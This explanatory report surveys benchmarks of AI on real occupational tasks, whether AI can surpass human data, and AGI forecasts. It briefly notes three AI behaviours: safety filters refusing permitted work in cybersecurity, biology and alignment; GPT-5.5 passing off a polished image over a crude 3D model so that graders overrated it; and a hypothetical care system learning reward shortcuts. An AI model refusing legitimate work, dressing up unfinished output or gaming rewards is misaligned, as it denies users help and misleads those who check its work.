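3. Five language models answered each scenario in at most 700 words. The researchers used 41 models in all, released between June 2023 and August 2025.
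4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that the scenario was realistic, then rated the answers from 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. In it, 60% of answers received a rating of 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

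The title contrasts two ways AI could improve. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", they get gradually better at tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, in which the best models of 2025 beat those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The gains were also broadly similar across most groups of occupations.

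This is decent evidence for some shared ability. Developers may well have bought training material for law and finance, but they are less likely to have bought any for the paperwork of cleaning or farming, where success rates were also high. But the shared ability could be fairly narrow, such as reading a request and writing a clear, sensible reply. A model that gets better at this will produce more acceptable answers in every occupation.

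Success was lowest in law, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%, but these figures don't compare whole jobs. The study includes only the part of a mechanic's work that can end in a written answer, such as a maintenance report, and that part may be easier than a lawyer's writing.

The raters judged the text without finding out whether the advice worked, and a plan for reducing staff turnover can look acceptable and still fail. The newest models in the study were about 11 months old when the July 2026 version came out, so current models would probably do better on the same scenarios.

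### Why longer tasks were only slightly harder

Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rate fell by only six to seven percentage points when a task took people ten times as long, for example from 60% to about 53%. They also analysed the data behind METR's original time horizons and found a decline four times as steep, which would reduce 60% to about 34%. By METR's later estimate, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time task length doubles, which would reduce 60% to about 18%.

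The MIT researchers checked several possible reasons for the difference. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest barely changed the slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would make the curve look flatter than it is, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Mixing strong and weak models doesn't explain it either, because most of the individual models had flat curves.

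They think a more important reason is that the tasks differ in kind. METR's original tasks were mostly software and research problems with definite answers, where one unnoticed bug can ruin hours of work. A letter to parents can still be useful even if one paragraph is weak.

The format of the MIT test probably matters as well, because it left out much of what makes long tasks difficult. A real task that takes 20 hours usually involves finding information, opening files and talking to other people. In the test, the scenario supplied all the information, and the model wrote at most 700 words whether the task would take a person one hour or 20.

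A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. On the MIT data, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but small gains in success rate can produce large increases in that length. If the success rate falls by only seven percentage points when tasks are ten times as long, a seven-point gain multiplies the time horizon by ten. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate.

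### Whole freelance projects

Length also made little difference in a test with much longer tasks. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system receives the brief and input files and has to produce the finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan. Trained evaluators compare this with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

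The best system completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 38 of them (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

Part of this rise came from a better setup. The newer systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. But two other new models with a similar setup scored 6.3% and 8.3%, so much of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model itself.

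Success rates did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The evidence is thin, because even the best model succeeded on only 38 projects. Still, it makes METR's steep curve look more like a feature of software work than a general rule.

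### Where other tests get their tasks

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine largest sectors of the American economy, picked the occupations in each with the highest total pay, and kept those where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals in the resulting 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

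The best model won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons at launch. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, puts the record as of February 2026 at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). The model did not necessarily fail the other 26% of the tasks, since the expert's version may simply have been better. Two equally good professionals compared with each other would each score 57%, given the same share of ties.

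Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argue in *GDPx* that a test should cover the fields where the best models will earn the most money. They therefore chose 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and left out government, property and insurance. They also deliberately made the tasks very hard. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

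*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers personal errands instead of jobs. Koc, Washikar and colleagues grouped more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants and used the groups as starting points for 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. These tasks reflect what people want from an assistant, but they leave out whatever people don't ask for, perhaps because they assume it won't work.

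Office workers often have to decide which files matter before starting a task. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index skip this step by supplying only what the task needs. ShellBench includes it, with a median of 188 files per task, some of them out of date or contradictory. APEX-Agents also includes it, in a set of banking, consulting and law tasks that Brand and Burnham compare with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

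*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) is a test from Google DeepMind in which much of the information is in pictures. Professionals in 83 occupations wrote 200 tasks that use blueprints, X-rays, maps and charts. Most of the tasks require the model to produce a finished report, spreadsheet or presentation.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Human time | Context supplied | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
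| MIT study | O\*NET tasks where text could help | median 2.75 hours | scenario of about 150 words | workers judge whether the answer is usable without edits | above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (2025 models) |
| GDPval | professionals in 44 occupations | average 7 hours | only the files needed | experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | mostly past freelance projects | median 11.5 hours | only the files needed | people judge whether a client would accept it | 15.8% (July 2026) |
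| APEX-Agents | bankers, consultants and lawyers | average 2 hours | many irrelevant files | AI grader with a list of criteria | 30% (February 2026) |
| MKA | professionals in 83 occupations | under 8 hours | 7 files on average, many of them visual | AI grader, with partial credit | 73.3% (November 2026) |
| ShellBench | requests to AI assistants | – | median of 188 files | mostly an AI grader, and every criterion must pass | 62.5% (November 2026) |
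| GDPx | hard tasks in 11 valuable fields | – | – | – | 12% (November 2026) |

### How one model can score 71% and 12%

These differences remain large when the same model is tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.0% on MKA, 47.0% on ShellBench and at most 12% on GDPx, where Kan and colleagues call it the best all-round model.

The choice of tasks alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a profession has 1,000 tasks, and a model succeeds on 95% of the 700 easiest and 12% of the 300 hardest. The same model would score about 70% on a random sample of the profession's tasks and 12% on a test built only from the hardest 300.

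Law seems to be a case of this. Models produced usable answers to about half of the legal tasks in the MIT study, some of which were routine, even though these models were older than the ones that scored zero on GDPx. The zero shows that experts can still write legal tasks that every model fails, but not how often a lawyer meets such a task in an ordinary week.

Some failures have little to do with ability. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). A refusal counts as a failure, even if the model could have done the work.

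How long a model works on a task also affects its score. On MKA, GPT-6 Astra came last of four models. It averaged 29 turns per task, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result, while the winner, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 129. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found a similar pattern on its own version of GDPval. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that it would win roughly 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. It took 24 turns per task, and Sol took 45. Astra had the best average on ShellBench, so its low scores on the other two tests may reflect a tendency to stop early, which should be easier for a developer to fix than a missing skill.

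The figures also differ in what they show about breadth. The MIT result covers the widest range of occupations, but only written tasks that require short answers. The Remote Labor Index requires finished products, but it covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and leaves out projects that involve dealing with the client. GDPx is useful for tracking progress at the top of a few fields, but it is a poor guide to breadth because it leaves out most of the economy by design.

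Even a test with many occupations can depend on a narrow set of abilities. Singh and colleagues reran GDPval after removing the image-viewing tool from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The model scored 88.2% of the available points, compared with 88.1% with the tool, because it could get the important information from text and spreadsheets. On MKA, the same change lowered the score by 4.6 points overall, and by 34 to 72 points on the hard parts of some tasks with photographs or medical scans. So although GDPval covers 44 occupations, it hardly tests visual perception, which was the source of most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam.

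### How much depends on the pass mark

The pass rate in the MIT study depended heavily on the pass mark. The researchers applied three pass marks to the same answers and found that 60% were good enough to use without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

ShellBench has a more extreme case. In one task, the assistant must find a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) passed. Another 331 failed solely because the models didn't name the required files. Naming the files was part of the request, so these failures are real, but most hosts would have been happy with the choice of restaurant.

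MKA does the opposite and gives partial credit. The 73.3% in the table is the share of criteria that the best model met, weighted by importance. The same model scored 56.6% on the harder criteria, which not all older models met reliably. Neither figure is the share of tasks completed. An engineering drawing that meets 73% of its criteria might be nearly finished or unusable.

Singh and colleagues have a good reason not to require work to pass every criterion. Their tasks have about 71 criteria each, and their AI grader wrongly failed about 2.1% of the criteria that people had passed. If those errors were independent, a perfect piece of work would pass all 71 only about 22% of the time (0.979^71).

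ShellBench tasks have far fewer criteria, so a strict rule is more reasonable there. The rule also makes consistency easy to measure. Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, but all three on only 48.8%. The second number is more relevant to someone who wants to delegate a task without checking the result.

### Who does the grading

Human graders are expensive and don't always agree. Comparing two pieces of work for GDPval took an expert over an hour on average, and two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. A single verdict is therefore unreliable, although the average of hundreds can still be fairly accurate.

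AI graders are cheaper than human graders but can accept far too much work. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI grader until it matched human graders' overall verdict on older models, then tried it on newer models. The AI grader accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader had to open the 3D file to see the problem. If better models also get better at making work look finished, an AI grader may exaggerate progress.

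This is less of a worry for ShellBench and MKA because their graders mostly check specific facts. The ShellBench grader agreed with people on 89.9% of individual criteria, and the MKA grader agreed on 96.2%. But when Mazeika and colleagues tried grading freelance projects against lists of criteria, they found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they decided to have people judge each project as a whole.

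### From tasks to jobs

A success rate on text-based tasks says little about a whole job until it is multiplied by the share of the job that consists of such tasks. The MIT study supplies a rough figure for both. GPT-4 judged that a language model could help with 62.6% of O\*NET tasks, and the best models of 2025 succeeded on about 70% of those that take an hour and a half. If that rate held for all of them, the product would be:

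0.626 × 0.70 ≈ 0.44

The figure of 44% almost certainly overstates the share of human tasks that AI could do in 2025. A task passed GPT-4's filter if a model could save at least 10% of the time it took, so many of the 62.6% that passed are only partly text. If writing made up half of the average task that passed, the figure would fall to 22%. The filter also relied on GPT-4's estimates of the time saved, which nobody measured.

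Counting tasks instead of hours causes another error. Suppose an accountant spends 90% of the working week on text-based tasks and a nurse spends 25%. The success rates come from the MIT study's figures for their occupational groups.

| Job | Share of hours on text-based tasks (invented) | Success rate | Share of hours covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 90% | 55.6% | 50% |
| Nurse | 25% | 64.9% | 16% |

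Models did better on the nurse's written work than on the accountant's, but they cover about a third as much of the nurse's job. Progress on written work can't raise the share of the nurse's job they cover above 25%.

Even the accountant's 50% is not the share of the work that an employer could hand over. In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates that way. The researchers gave the models everything they needed, but at work the information may be incomplete, hard to bring together or legally restricted.

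A worker also has to check whether the AI's work is acceptable. Suppose this takes an hour, and the worker redoes the whole task if it isn't. For a seven-hour task and a 74% success rate, as on GDPval, the average time is 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. The median project on the Remote Labor Index takes 11.5 hours, and with a 15.8% success rate the AI saves an average of 0.158 × 11.5 = 1.8 hours before checking, so a check longer than that wastes time. A rise in the success rate can therefore make little practical difference until the average time saved exceeds the time spent checking, after which it can make a large difference.

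This calculation assumes that the worker notices every failure, which is optimistic. The evidence comes from a 2023 experiment, the source of the phrase "jagged frontier", in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated over 40% better. The researchers also chose one task that they expected to be beyond its abilities, a business problem that required combining figures in a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

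GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the same problem. But the consultants were skilled and working in their own field, and some of them evidently accepted wrong answers that they could have avoided by working alone. If a model succeeded on 74% of tasks and a reviewer missed a quarter of its failures, six or seven of every 100 tasks would go out with a serious fault.

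## Whether accumulated data can carry systems beyond human experience

Tests of real work mostly judge an AI system against what a competent professional would produce. Because these systems learn largely from things people wrote and did, it may seem that matching people is the best they could ever manage. There are at least four ways to get further than any one person's experience:

1. Pool the records of many people or machines.
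2. Average out the errors that individuals make.
3. Search through many possible answers and keep the ones that pass a check.
4. Let the system try things and learn from the results.

Pooling and averaging data can let a system outperform any individual, but everything it learns still comes from what people did or machines recorded. Searching and trying things out can also produce results nobody has reached before.

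### Pooling many records

Waymo keeps its cars' recordings, so it can use one car's mistake to correct the whole fleet. A human driver who brakes late for a cyclist can tell his friends about it, but he can't pass on his reflexes, and most of what he learned is lost when he stops driving.

Cheap storage makes this kind of pooling possible. Hilbert and López (2011) estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* that the world's devices could hold 2.6 exabytes (2.6 billion gigabytes) in 1986 and 295 exabytes in 2007. The market research firm IDC put the figure for 2020 at about 6,700 exabytes. The two estimates use different methods, but that difference is far too small to explain growth of more than 2,000 times since 1986.

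Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, so Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to about 350 lifetimes of driving. The extra experience matters most for rare events. If a hazard occurs once in every ten million miles, that driver has about a 7.5% chance of encountering it in a lifetime, while the fleet should have encountered it about 27 times.

Stored data alone provides no information about a case that nobody recorded. If the hazard occurs once in a billion miles, there is about a three in four chance that the fleet's records don't include it, and more storage wouldn't change that. The system might still cope, but only if what it learned from other cases generalises to this one. A company's files also don't show what would have happened if it had kept open a factory that it closed.

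According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model can also pool the written knowledge of many specialists, as long as each of them mostly writes about their own subject. It can learn to combine facts from different specialists if its training text is varied enough and includes examples of such combinations. No single person has read all of medicine and all of law, so a model could contain more knowledge than any one person, even if all of it was already known to someone.

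Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but people can mistake it for discovering a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts.

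### Averaging out individual errors

Suppose three chess players each have a 70% chance of choosing the better of two moves, and their mistakes are unrelated. They choose the move by majority vote.

- All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
- Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441.
- The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784.

If three players are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right more often than any one of them. If all three learned from the same book and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent but each player is right only 40% of the time, voting reduces the figure to about 35%.

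A model that learns to predict people's choices can act as a vote of this kind among them, depending on its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely options. If 60% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make various mistakes, a model at temperature 1 plays the best move about 60% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one.

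Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small networks to predict the next character in written game records, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 100 games against each of three levels of the program Stockfish.

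At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the one trained only on players rated 1000 or below. A player rated 1450 would be expected to score roughly 93% against one rated 1000. The third network did no better than the best players it had learned from.

Low temperature is essential here. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces its players' choices in their exact proportions can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. The advantage of a low temperature came mainly from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders.

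The third network probably failed because its players made less varied mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in common positions, mostly near the start or end of a game. If players rated up to 1500 tend to overlook the same things, a vote among them won't correct those oversights.

Averaging is a poor explanation for any really new idea, because a move that no player in the training data would consider gets no votes, however many games the data includes. Zhang and colleagues say that their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

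### Searching for answers and checking them

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, one could find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, which succeeds on the 23rd try, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

A system that is usually wrong can therefore still solve a problem if it can make many attempts and has a reliable way to check them. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of being right. After 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is about 95%. With a perfect checker, the system can discard all the wrong answers. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers would pass about 30 of them along with about three right ones, so most accepted answers would be wrong.

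Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which people can write proofs that a computer verifies step by step. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains. A person still has to check that this statement is the problem people care about.

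### Problems with no known solution

Open problems are a good test of whether a system can go beyond its training data, because the data contains no solution to copy. But companies choose which successes to announce. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, it did not disclose how many other problems it had tried, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

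Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts failures as well as successes. Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems, about a tenth of those still unsolved, that he considered important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of papers. To succeed, it must write a Lean proof or disproof that passes an automatic checker.

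As of 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models had solved none. Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the money went on failed attempts, which Epoch AI could identify automatically.

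Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, but solved two others only once in three attempts each. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI. The 25% is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because spending was not capped and OpenAI used a different model.

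In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The 372 groups suggest a success rate of around 9%, although OpenAI chose the problems and published only the results it considered significant.

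### What outsiders have verified

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Outsiders can check these proofs by running them, without trusting OpenAI. Human readers have to check the rest, and some have already turned out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may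 be serious.

Three other results concern problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The table compares them with the two sets above.

| Result | Independent checking | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems (Astra) | Epoch AI ran every proof through an automatic checker | mathematicians have yet to explain the ideas |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Lean proofs for a third to 42% of the main results | most results need human review |
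| Navier–Stokes, on the flow of fluids (OpenAI) | a Cambridge team compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they differ | the written argument |
| Yang–Mills, existence part only (OpenAI) | five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matches the problem | OpenAI had not released the written proof when they accepted it |
| Riemann hypothesis, on prime numbers (Anthropic) | two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof | people don't yet fully understand it |

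Anders Hansen, who led the Cambridge team, thinks the Lean code probably solves the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In a dispute over credit, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

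The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest verification. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof the next day. Anthropic researchers then used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran their own checks and found no errors. By early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

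AI has helped produce mathematics that nobody knew before, which pooling or averaging alone could not have done. It is harder to tell how far the ideas depart from human ones. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude supplied key steps beyond Alpöge's expertise. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that he believes ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. On his account, AI mainly contributed a great deal of skilled labour to a known plan.

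Some of OpenAI's October results look less familiar. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She calls the proof's central construction "completely new" and bizarre. Another manuscript answers a question that Aaronson co-posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. If that proof holds, the model can't have reached the answer by averaging expert opinion.

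Checking proofs is also getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September 2026 to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code, and that by November the company said it could do the same work in 30 hours. This should help AI systems check their own work across most of mathematics, but not on questions that nobody can state in Lean.

### Learning from the system's own trials

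Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, so the system can get better with practice, whereas a search can discard its failed attempts and leave the system no better at the next problem.

The classic case is AlphaZero, which learned without any record of how people play. Silver and colleagues report that it played 44 million games of chess against itself. That is about 200 times as many as a person would play in 60 years at ten games a day. During training, AlphaZero rediscovered the most popular human openings, and it became stronger than Stockfish, which was already far better than any human player.

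This was possible because a computer could play a board game in seconds, the rules determined who had won, and losing did no harm.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI in general should now move in this direction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models became so general by learning from human data.
2. Developers have used up much of the best human data, or soon will.
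3. Imitating people can't produce insights that people don't yet have.
4. A system's own experience is a source of data that grows and improves as the system does.
5. Systems should therefore learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens, with rewards that come from the world instead of from a person's opinion of the plan.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. The argument also fits Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". According to The Decoder's summary of the essay in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the biggest advances came from machines that improved themselves with a lot of computing and little built-in human knowledge.

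The claim about data has decent support for text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they projected that, on current trends, training sets will be about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They put that stock at around 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At four bytes each, these would fit on about 60 large hard disks, so the limit is the supply of useful human-written text rather than storage capacity.

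Progress could continue even if developers run out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could use text generated by models, transfer from fields with more data, and methods that learn more from each example. The period in which they forecast that text would run out began in 2026, and models still improved quickly that year. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's view, since developers were also using a lot of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

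The chess networks surpassed the players they imitated, and search can surpass those players by more, so the claim about imitation is too strong if it means that a model trained on human data can never surpass people. Silver and Sutton are more convincing when they say that a person's rating of a plan is a poor reward for originality. A rater who doesn't see why an unusual plan would work will mark it down, and the system will learn to avoid it.

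### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The transfer experiments suggested that reinforcement learning often brings out skills that a language model already has. If that is all it does, it can't take a model beyond what it learned from human text.

Researchers usually investigate this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems while the trained model solves only the first, so training has made the model more reliable on one problem but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

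*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across several families of models and training methods. It concluded that the lines of reasoning a trained model uses were all already present in the base model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an exception. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. For models from three families, scores rose both with one attempt per problem and with 256. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can add abilities, but not that a model can find such reasoning by itself, because the new reasoning came from the teacher.

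Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Reading the reasoning as well as the answers helps rule out lucky guesses.

Whether a capability was "already present" before training is a matter of degree. AlphaZero began by choosing moves at random, so it could have played any brilliant game from the start. But with 30 legal moves each turn, its chance of playing 40 particular moves in a row was about 1 in 10^59, so it would be odd to say that training only brought out a skill it already had. Similarly, if a language model has one chance in a million of producing some argument and training raises this to one in two, the model has for practical purposes gained a new ability.

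The sceptical result is good evidence about the training methods and scale tested, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't add abilities, because AlphaZero is a clear counterexample. Whether a language model can also gain new abilities this way probably depends on how long it practises and whether it solves hard problems often enough to learn from them. The 2026 mathematical results can't settle this, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the unreleased model, and a long search could have produced some of the proofs without any new ability.

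### Tasks that are hard to record, simulate or check

To go beyond human experience, a system seems to need plentiful records, a good simulator or a reliable check that is easy to run. The table gives a rough judgement of what several tasks offer.

| Task | Records | Simulator | Check on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | millions of games | perfect | immediate and exact |
| Proving theorems | a large literature | not needed | automatic, once somebody has stated the problem |
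| Driving | millions of miles | good for ordinary traffic | quick for crashes |
| Nursing | charts, but little of what happens at the bedside | poor | slow, and other causes interfere |
| Running a company | few large decisions, mostly private | poor | years later, with nothing to compare |
| Politics | speeches, votes and laws | poor | people disagree about what success is |

Learning from real trials can be much slower in business than in chess, where AlphaZero could play millions of games in an afternoon. Suppose a certain way of reorganising raises a firm's chance of surviving five years from 50% to 55%, which would be a valuable discovery. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 1,560 firms that reorganised, and as many that didn't, for five years.

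Pooling data could help, because an AI system that advised 3,000 firms could compare their results, which no human executive has ever been able to do. But the economy may have changed by the time the results arrive, and advice that helps one firm at its rivals' expense stops working once its rivals follow it too.

Silver and Sutton propose that systems learn from measurable signals in the world. A system that gives health advice could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. This is reasonable where the signal is close to the goal, but in much care work it isn't. A system rewarded when a frightened child stops crying may learn to hand over sweets or a screen. A nurse might occasionally do the same, but a system that practises millions of times will find far more of these shortcuts.

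More data wouldn't provide the missing way to check political decisions. A simulator could in principle predict what a new tax would do to employment and house prices, but it couldn't determine how much unemployment is worth accepting for cheaper houses, because voters disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

A program can reliably check some parts of these jobs, such as whether a drug dose is correct or a staff rota covers every shift, and a system could become better than any person at those parts. But in the transfer experiments, practice in mathematics and coding did little for scores in law and medicine, so there is little reason to assume that the system would also improve at the rest of the job.

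Few human tasks require a system to go beyond human experience, however, because it would only have to do the work as well as a competent person. Competent nurses and managers learned their jobs without a simulator, through a few years of practice, correction from colleagues, and a lifetime of dealing with people. If somebody recorded such careers, pooling the records could give a system the equivalent of thousands of them. At present, hospitals record a patient's temperature every few hours but rarely record what a nurse said to calm the patient down.

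## What experts forecast and what their forecasts assume

Nobody can yet measure how well AI systems will do at work that leaves few records, such as nursing, so forecasters have to estimate it. Their dates for AI that can do nearly all human work range from 2027 to the end of the century.

These forecasts are informed judgements about generalisation rather than measurements of it. Anyone who expects such AI by 2040 is making an assumption about how far present abilities will extend to untested tasks. Averaging many experts' answers cancels some individual errors, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption they all share.

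### The newest surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's answers to questions in April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

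The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which would happen in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two different questions.

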